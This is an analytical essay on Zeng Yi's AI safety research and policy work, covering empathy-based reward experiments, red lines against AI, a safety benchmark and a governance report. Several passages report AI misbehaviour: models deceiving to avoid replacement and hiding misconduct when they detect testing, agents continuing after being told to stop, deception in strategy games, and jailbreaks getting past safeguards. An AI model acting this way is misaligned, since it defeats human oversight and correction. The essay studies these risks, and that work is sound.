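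Tong and colleagues compared their method with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method that learns only from the task reward, and with Empathy DQN, an earlier method that assumes others have goals like the agent's own. They averaged results over six training runs with different random seeds. DQN rescued people only when breaking the vat was a shortcut to the goal. Empathy DQN did well when the person was near the shortest path but poorly when a rescue needed a detour. Neither method avoided breaking vats.

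They also trained the agent with each term removed. The first figure in the table is the share of vats left at the end. Where someone is trapped, a second figure gives the share of people rescued.

| Environment | Task reward only | Plus side-effect term | Plus empathy term | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, nobody trapped | 0.038 | 0.995 | 0.007 | 0.992 |
| Basic, person trapped | 0.013 / 0.987 | 0.997 / 0.003 | 0.000 / 1.000 | 0.002 / 0.998 |
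| Person off to the side | 1.000 / 0.000 | 1.000 / 0.000 | 0.002 / 0.998 | 0.002 / 0.998 |
| C-shape, nobody trapped | 0.499 | 0.666 | 0.497 | 0.666 |
| C-shape, person trapped | 0.502 / 0.003 | 0.733 / 0.002 | 0.498 / 0.998 | 0.502 / 0.995 |
| Detour | 0.973 / 0.035 | 1.000 / 0.000 | 0.561 / 1.000 | 0.519 / 0.997 |

In the detour environment, the rescue rate rose from 0.035 with the task reward alone to 0.997 with the full reward. The empathy term accounts for the whole increase, since the rate reaches 1.000 without the side-effect term. The side-effect term matters when nobody is trapped, raising the share of surviving vats from 0.007 to 0.992 in the basic case. When someone is trapped, it hardly changes the result, and in the detour environment slightly fewer vats survive with it (0.519) than without it (0.561). A rescue has to break at least one vat, but Tong and colleagues designed the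 detour environment so that the agent would take a longer route to spare an empty one, and the figures don't show that the side-effect term achieves this.

They explain that leaving vats unbroken may also be in other people's interest. This may follow from the formulas, because both terms use the same imaginary values and the state includes every vat. A needless breakage can therefore lower the other person's values as well as the agent's. When nobody else is in the grid, only the penalty protects the vats.

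Tong and colleagues also say that in the C-shaped case, when nobody is trapped, the agent reaches the goal without smashing anything, but on average it smashed a third of the vats. The path they show may come from one of the better runs.

The experiment shows that one reward formula can balance a task, a rescue and damage to property. It does not show a machine developing motives of its own, because the designers wrote both "intrinsic" motives into the reward. In their favour, most of the settings they tried gave the two terms equal weight, so the agent did not need a heavier weight for rescue to put the person before the vat. When both weights were as low as 1, though, the agent could again break empty vats to take a shortcut.

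The agent's empathy is also limited, because it considers only whether the other person has more options, not what that person wants. It would presumably "rescue" someone who was hiding in the vat from an attacker. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not make the agent understand human morality and that the environment is too simple. They did not test large models, but they hope to use language models later. The method worked about as well with ordinary neurons as with spiking ones, so the altruism did not depend on a brain-like network.

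### Other work on machine empathy

Independent researchers have found some support for parts of the ladder. Wyrick trained small, ordinary networks on a cooperation game called "Frog and Toad". Some units came to respond both to the network's own distress and to its partner's, much as mirror neurons in animals respond both to doing something and to seeing it done. This happened when the network was neither too large nor too small and the two players' outcomes in the game depended on each other.

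The evidence from language models is more surprising for Zeng, because it suggests that they may already have something like the disposition he wants. Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, looked inside three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters for a willingness to sacrifice efficiency at a task to meet a human need. The detectors scored at least 0.996 in all three, including a model without safety training, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But Cadile could also push two of the models away from empathy while their answers stayed coherent, so an internal disposition can still be tampered with.

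People rate language models' answers as highly empathetic, but it is unclear whether those answers rest on a representation of the user's emotions or only on the statistics of empathetic language (*From Encoding to Generation*, 2026).

In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) most clearly separated understanding others from caring about them. Their agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. A parameter λ, from 0 to 1, sets how much weight an agent gives to the other's payoff instead of its own. At λ = 0, predicting the opponent better did not lead agents to cooperate.

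In a single round, the agent's best choice depends on the weight λ. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 5(1 − λ), so the agent should cooperate once λ exceeds 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting 1, so it should cooperate once λ exceeds 0.2. Above 0.4, it cooperates with everyone, including a partner who takes advantage of it every time. Albarracin and colleagues found this weakness in repeated play, where less empathic agents systematically exploited more empathic ones. Their result supports Zeng's view that theory of mind is not enough on its own. But they set λ by hand, and Tong and colleagues also chose the weight on empathy, so neither experiment shows how an AI would come to care by itself.

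### Intrinsic alignment and external oversight

Zeng and colleagues propose combining intrinsic alignment, in which good conduct arises from the AI's own sense of self and empathy, with external oversight, in which humans and automated tools check and correct the AI. Automated tests would look for cases where an AI's values depart from human ones, explain what went wrong and correct it. The safeguards would change as the AI developed and as human values changed.

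Internal empathy and external constraints are each meant to make up for a weakness in the other. An AI that follows rules without understanding them may fail in situations the rules don't cover. An AI with its own sense of justice may act on it in a dilemma where people would choose differently, so humans must set its priorities and the boundaries it may not cross. Theory of mind is the clearest case for having both, because an AI could also use it to deceive people. Zeng and colleagues would therefore pair it with affective empathy, external constraints and human oversight.

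Zeng and colleagues' argument against RLHF also applies to the overseers. If people can't judge what a superintelligence does, they will struggle to judge whether its empathy is real, and automated tools help only if people can trust them. Zeng and colleagues reply that the work has to start early, while AI is still controllable, much as one teaches a child. Bostrom's point that agents tend to protect their final goals would support their case, because an AI that truly cared about people would have a reason to go on caring, but it would also give an AI with a slightly wrong version of empathy a reason to keep that version.

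*AwarenessBench* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite, advising developers to improve other abilities without giving models a lasting picture of themselves. Its reason is that if a model became conscious, training, copying and shutting it down would become moral questions. Zeng accepts that living AI would have claims of its own. But giving a machine a self, the lowest stage of his ladder, may weaken the external half of his framework, because overseers would have more reason to hesitate before switching it off.

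## Warnings, red lines and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance

Zeng's public statements give overseers little reason to hesitate. Since 2023 he has warned repeatedly that AI could end humanity, and he has helped draw up lists of things it must never do.

### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Zeng signed it, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Two months later he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a shorter declaration that places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement lists him among the AI scientists, and TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese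 researchers* (2023) names him as one of three Chinese experts among more than 370 signatories. In June, Zeng's *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023) called for a Global AI Safety Committee that would include every country.

On 18 July 2023 the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI and invited two experts, Zeng and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Zeng said he was giving his personal view. Much of his speech was about war. He wanted humans to control all AI-enabled weapons and to keep the final decision on nuclear weapons. He also wanted AI kept out of negotiations between countries, because it could amplify human deception and distrust.

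He then told the Council that both near-term and long-term AI "carry a risk of causing human extinction". (MIRI quotes a slightly different wording, in which AI might also replace humankind.) In the near term, he said, people have found no protection against an AI that exploits human weaknesses, and such an AI would not know what humans, life and death are. In the long term, he said, nobody has given superintelligence a practical reason to protect humankind, and finding one may take decades. He suggested that people may need to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment.

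Zeng's near-term reason is incomplete because he did not explain how a system that understands nothing would go from exploiting weaknesses to killing everyone. His remarks on diplomacy suggest one route, in which AI feeds distrust between nuclear powers until they go to war. Such a war would be a catastrophe, but it would not necessarily cause human extinction. If nobody knows a defence, then nobody can rule extinction out, but that does not make it likely.

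### The case for slowing down

Zeng made his fullest case for caution in an interview with Peng Fei, a commentator at *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. The interview appeared on 9 January 2026, and China Daily ran English excerpts in February under the headline "Better slow than sorry".

*为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026; Chinese original) discusses why superintelligence worries people around the world. Peng put to Zeng the optimistic view that every great technology has caused upheaval, but people have always benefited once governance caught up. Zeng replied that superintelligence might have an understanding of its own, which no earlier tool had. Its abilities could amplify a small mismatch between its goals and human values into a disaster. It would also learn from the bad conduct that people have recorded online. He added that current models already deceive people to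 avoid being replaced, and hide misconduct when they notice that someone is testing them.

He therefore wants safety to be a model's "gene", which nobody can delete, and he opposes weakening safeguards to make models more capable. He would rather slow down a little than rush humanity into a danger it can't escape. But he also told the Security Council that it may take decades to give superintelligence a reason to protect people. If it does, a slight delay would help only if superintelligence were also decades away.

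It is also unclear which countries should slow down. In Chinese, Zeng places a special duty to prevent reckless development on "developed countries" with advanced technology, but the English excerpts have only "countries with advanced AI technologies". The English wording plainly includes China. Because China officially counts itself a developing country, the Chinese wording seems aimed mainly at the United States and its allies.

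Peng had opened the interview with the Future of Life Institute's call, released on 22 October 2025, to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. Zeng explained why people were worried but did not say whether he had signed. The institute's newsletter lists Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University as a signatory, and Hardin (2026) lists many others in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Neither list includes Zeng, but both are short selections from almost 65,000 signatures, so he may still have signed. The demand for safety first is close to his own position. A prohibition would be harder to reconcile with his laboratory's goal of building conscious machines, and with his 2021 survey, from which he and Sun concluded that preventing strong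 AI would go against the majority.

### Trust and distrust

In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues try to combine the warnings and the hope of harmony in one scheme. They define an existential risk as one that affects all of humanity, harms people as severely as possible and lasts so long that life never returns to normal. They consider only risks that AI causes directly, which excludes, for example, a nuclear strike by a country that envies a rival's AI.

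Zeng and his co-authors distinguish two ways of thinking about advanced AI. Constructive thinking starts from trust and aims for a harmonious symbiosis, which involves setting out a vision of the future and developing AI that understands and shares human values. Preventive thinking presumes distrust, so people set prohibitions before a threat appears and then keep monitoring AI and those who build it. In terms of Zeng's triangle, the first approach prepares for a partner and the second for an enemy. They want both because nobody knows which one will arrive.

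For prevention, they break an AI catastrophe into a chain of three events. Something inside or outside the AI triggers a critical failure. The AI then departs from its purpose and starts to harm people. Finally, the harm grows until it threatens human existence. People can intervene at each event by filtering out dangerous triggers, detecting and containing a failure quickly, or hindering its spread.

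The paper mentions the possibility of a criminal trying to take over every self-driving car in a country. The AI could refuse the order. If it obeyed, human supervisors might notice and stop it. If they were too slow, a rule that no AI may alter the traffic system without permission could still limit the damage.

### The four red lines

A red line is something that AI systems, or the people who build and use them, must never do. In March 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among leading scientists, agreed on five red lines in Beijing. Zeng signed that statement and those from the Oxford and Venice meetings, according to the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* list of participants. His paper nevertheless describes the five as "somewhat ad hoc", though it grants that they were a first step. It proposes four red lines and sorts the Beijing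 ones under them.

| Red line | What AI must not do | Beijing red lines it is meant to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Bypass or mislead human oversight of critical decisions | Deception, power seeking |
| Mass action | Help anyone to act against large numbers of people without their consent, as in mass surveillance or manipulation | None |
| Infrastructure | Change the operating rules of systems such as energy, transport and finance without human authorisation | Cyberattacks, partly power seeking |
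| Research | Independently develop technologies that endanger humanity or have no clear benefit for it | Autonomous replication or improvement, help with weapons |

Zeng and his co-authors link three of these to the chain. The ban on mass action filters out triggers, oversight allows a quick response to failure, and the infrastructure rule slows the spread of harm. They do not link the research rule to the chain in this way, which makes their list a little ad hoc too.

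The match with the Beijing list is also looser than it appears in the table. The Beijing rule on weapons bars AI from substantially helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction. The research rule bars an AI from doing research independently, so it does not cover a chatbot that explains a recipe to a terrorist. The ban on mass action would have to cover that case. The research rule also may not cover an AI that copies itself to another data centre. The infrastructure rule fits that case better, and the paper says that this rule limits self-replication. Together, the four rules still cover most of what the Beijing list covers.

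They admit that the wording needs work. Someone has to define a "critical decision", and society approves some mass actions, for example through democratic votes. An AI on social media might also influence millions of people without breaking any operating rule.

### Can a living AI accept them?

These bans are hard to reconcile with the autonomy that Zeng would grant living AI. His 2023 principles give it a claim to privacy, but the oversight rule requires humans to know about and control every critical decision. Taken literally, the rule even forbids an AI to be capable of misleading its overseers, and the paper mentions theory of mind as one means of misleading them. Theory of mind is also a stage on Zeng's path to moral AI, so the rule would outlaw the machine he hopes to build. It makes more sense as a ban on the act of deceiving, though overseers might then discover a breach only after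 the damage was done.

The research rule is just as strict, even though the superintelligence it restricts is supposed to help write the laws. A superintelligence that studied its own mind with no benefit to humans would break the rule. Zeng and his co-authors would allow such work only if it were crucial for further AI development and humans supervised every stage.

Zeng believes in harmony but still wants prohibitions in case AI's inner morality fails. In the paper, he and his colleagues class the symbiosis principles, value alignment and machine ethics as attempts to give AI the right internal mechanism. Red lines are an external safeguard that should prevent an existential disaster even if that mechanism breaks down. The oversight rule would also settle the case of the superintelligence that refused an inspection, in favor of the supervisors.

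The answer leaves open how much freedom a trustworthy AI would have. A crash barrier doesn't restrict a careful driver, but supervision of every critical decision would have to restrict even a kind AI every day, because nobody can see from outside whether its morality has failed. Zeng has presented the red lines on a slide headed "From Risk Prevention to Optimizing Symbiosis", which suggests that distrust comes first and partnership later. The red lines paper gives no test for when to move from one to the other.

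In 2025 Zeng took the idea to a wider audience by signing the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched during the UN General Assembly. Beijing-AISI signed as an organisation. The call asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines with strong enforcement, but it leaves the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats. In his statement for it, Zeng again drew on Wang Yangming's doctrine, asking for "unity of knowing and acting" from both humans and AI. The phrase suits constructive thinking better than preventive thinking, because if red lines exist in case an AI's conscience fails, nobody can count on the AI to uphold them.

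### Beijing-AISI

Zeng now does much of his safety work through Beijing-AISI, which a Beijing city bureau supervises. By April 2025 he also described himself as founding director of the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. The institute and the laboratory share most of their researchers. Of the 21 people who wrote the institute's main benchmark, 19 belong to both, and most also work in Zeng's BrainCog laboratory.

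China's counterpart to national bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), not Beijing-AISI, despite the latter's similar name. Beijing-AISI has official backing from a city, but it is not among the listed members of CnAISDA, the main national network. Individual experts seem to have played a large part in creating CnAISDA. MIRI cites a 2025 study of it by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, titled *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*.

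### ForesightSafety Bench

At the Security Council in 2023, Clark argued that sensible regulation starts with the ability to test AI systems, and that no standards for such tests existed. In February 2026, Beijing-AISI published a large set of tests, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which divides risk into 20 areas and 94 finer categories, in three tiers.

The fundamental tier has seven areas, including privacy, illegal use, hate, and risky behaviour by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human help). The extended tier covers robots, scientific research, social manipulation, the environment, and catastrophic and existential risks such as self-replication and loss of control. The industrial tier covers eight fields, including medicine and finance.

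Tong and colleagues tested 22 language models with ordinary requests and with five kinds of jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Among the 18 models they ranked overall, Anthropic's Claude models were the safest, with the DeepSeek and GPT models level with them or close behind. Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama models were less consistent under attack. The Llama models looked robust against direct requests for harmful content, but jailbreaks raised the share of successful attacks several-fold, and in some cases by orders of magnitude.

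Nearly all the models did well on fundamental content safety and in the industrial tier. They did much worse on agents, science, robots, social conduct and existential risks. Some agents kept pursuing a goal after a human told them to stop, the kind of conduct the oversight red line forbids. In strategy games, models deceived others without instruction.

The researchers also found that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version built for long reasoning, was less safe than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2. They take this as evidence that better reasoning may erode safety. One pair of models is weak evidence for that, and their other results count against it. Gemini 3 Flash Preview resisted attacks on fundamental safety much better than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

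A ranking shows which models are safer than others, but not whether any is safe enough. Newer models have also replaced many of those tested. The most serious problem is that models hide misconduct if they notice a test, as Zeng himself said in January 2026. A good score on existential risk could therefore mean that a model is safe, or that it recognised the question as a test. Bad scores are more informative, since a model is unlikely to fake them.

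### The World Internet Conference report

In November 2026 Zeng's group turned its attention from models to governments. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assesses how well 24 countries were prepared for the risks of the most advanced AI, using 22 indicators and public information up to 31 August 2026. Zeng led the study with Qiao Qian of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Contributors came from companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei.

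Most of the countries had made progress on laws and institutions. They were weaker at testing AI, checking whether companies keep their promises, and deciding who is responsible when something goes wrong.

| Task | Share of the 24 countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Detecting and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | Around 40% |
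| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Under 40% |
| Controlling AI agents and tracing responsibility for them | About one-third |
| Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders | Under 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About one-quarter |
| Limiting AI's permissions and controlling its deployment | About one-fifth |

These gaps matter because Zeng's red lines depend on enforcement, and governments have mostly built the parts of the system that write rules. A quick response to AI failure requires people to report incidents and act on them, and the infrastructure rule has little effect in a country that cannot limit an AI's permissions.

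The figures are rough because an arrangement that looks stable in public documents may not work in an emergency. Thirteen of the countries have high incomes and only three are in the two lowest income groups, so the comparison with poorer countries is especially weak. Qiao and colleagues also exclude military AI, which took up much of Zeng's speech to the Security Council.

Their language on extinction is more cautious than Zeng's. They treat fraud, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns. They place catastrophic and existential risks last of five areas, saying that the evidence comes "mainly from capability evaluations and expert assessments" and that the triggers and likelihood are uncertain. But they also say that humanity lacks "rigorous scientific guarantees" of control over superintelligence, and that losing control could have existential consequences.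 They advise caution in research that could lead to superintelligence until adequate safety is established. Four months earlier, a Guancha headline had carried Zeng's blunter warning that the risk of AI replacing humans and driving them extinct has always existed.

The two positions are compatible, since a risk can be real without anyone knowing how likely it is. They probably differ partly because the report has dozens of contributors and had to use words that all of them could accept. The report states that it does not represent any individual's position. It also defines superintelligence more conventionally than Zeng does, as AI that matches or exceeds the best humans in important areas, and does not suggest that such AI would be alive.

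Weeks before the Global Call's deadline, Qiao and colleagues still described red lines only as the subject of international discussions and initiatives. Zeng had helped put the idea on the agenda, but governments had not reached the agreement he had asked for.

### His standing in Chinese policy

Zeng has unusual official access for someone who talks about human extinction. He sits on national committees, the Communist Party's main newspaper has printed his warnings, and he co-led a report for an organisation close to the Chinese government. MIRI lists him among the promising signals from China, along with Xi Jinping's remarks about preventing loss of control.

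But Chinese policymakers seem largely to regard AI as governable. At the Security Council meeting where Zeng spoke of extinction, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, called AI a double-edged sword that is good or evil depending on how people use and regulate it. He treated AI as a tool and singled out its misuse by terrorists and extremists as a threat to peace. Peng's question in *People's Daily* reflected the same confidence that governance will eventually catch up.

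Policy has moved closer to Zeng's views on some points. He told the Security Council that AI should never pretend to be human, and China has since issued rules on human-like AI services. He has asked for an international body since 2023, and in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. This doesn't show that he caused either change, since many others wanted the same things. The new organisation also falls short of the committee of all countries he wants, and its stated purposes include promoting AI development as well as keeping AI safe.

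His more unusual ideas have had no comparable success. The Chinese rules that Qiao and colleagues list cover generative AI services, labels on AI-made content, human-like interaction and agents, all of which involve products people already use. Zeng's influence is easier to see in what Chinese institutions are willing to discuss than in what the government requires of AI companies. He has yet to persuade the government to adopt even the slight slowdown he proposes.
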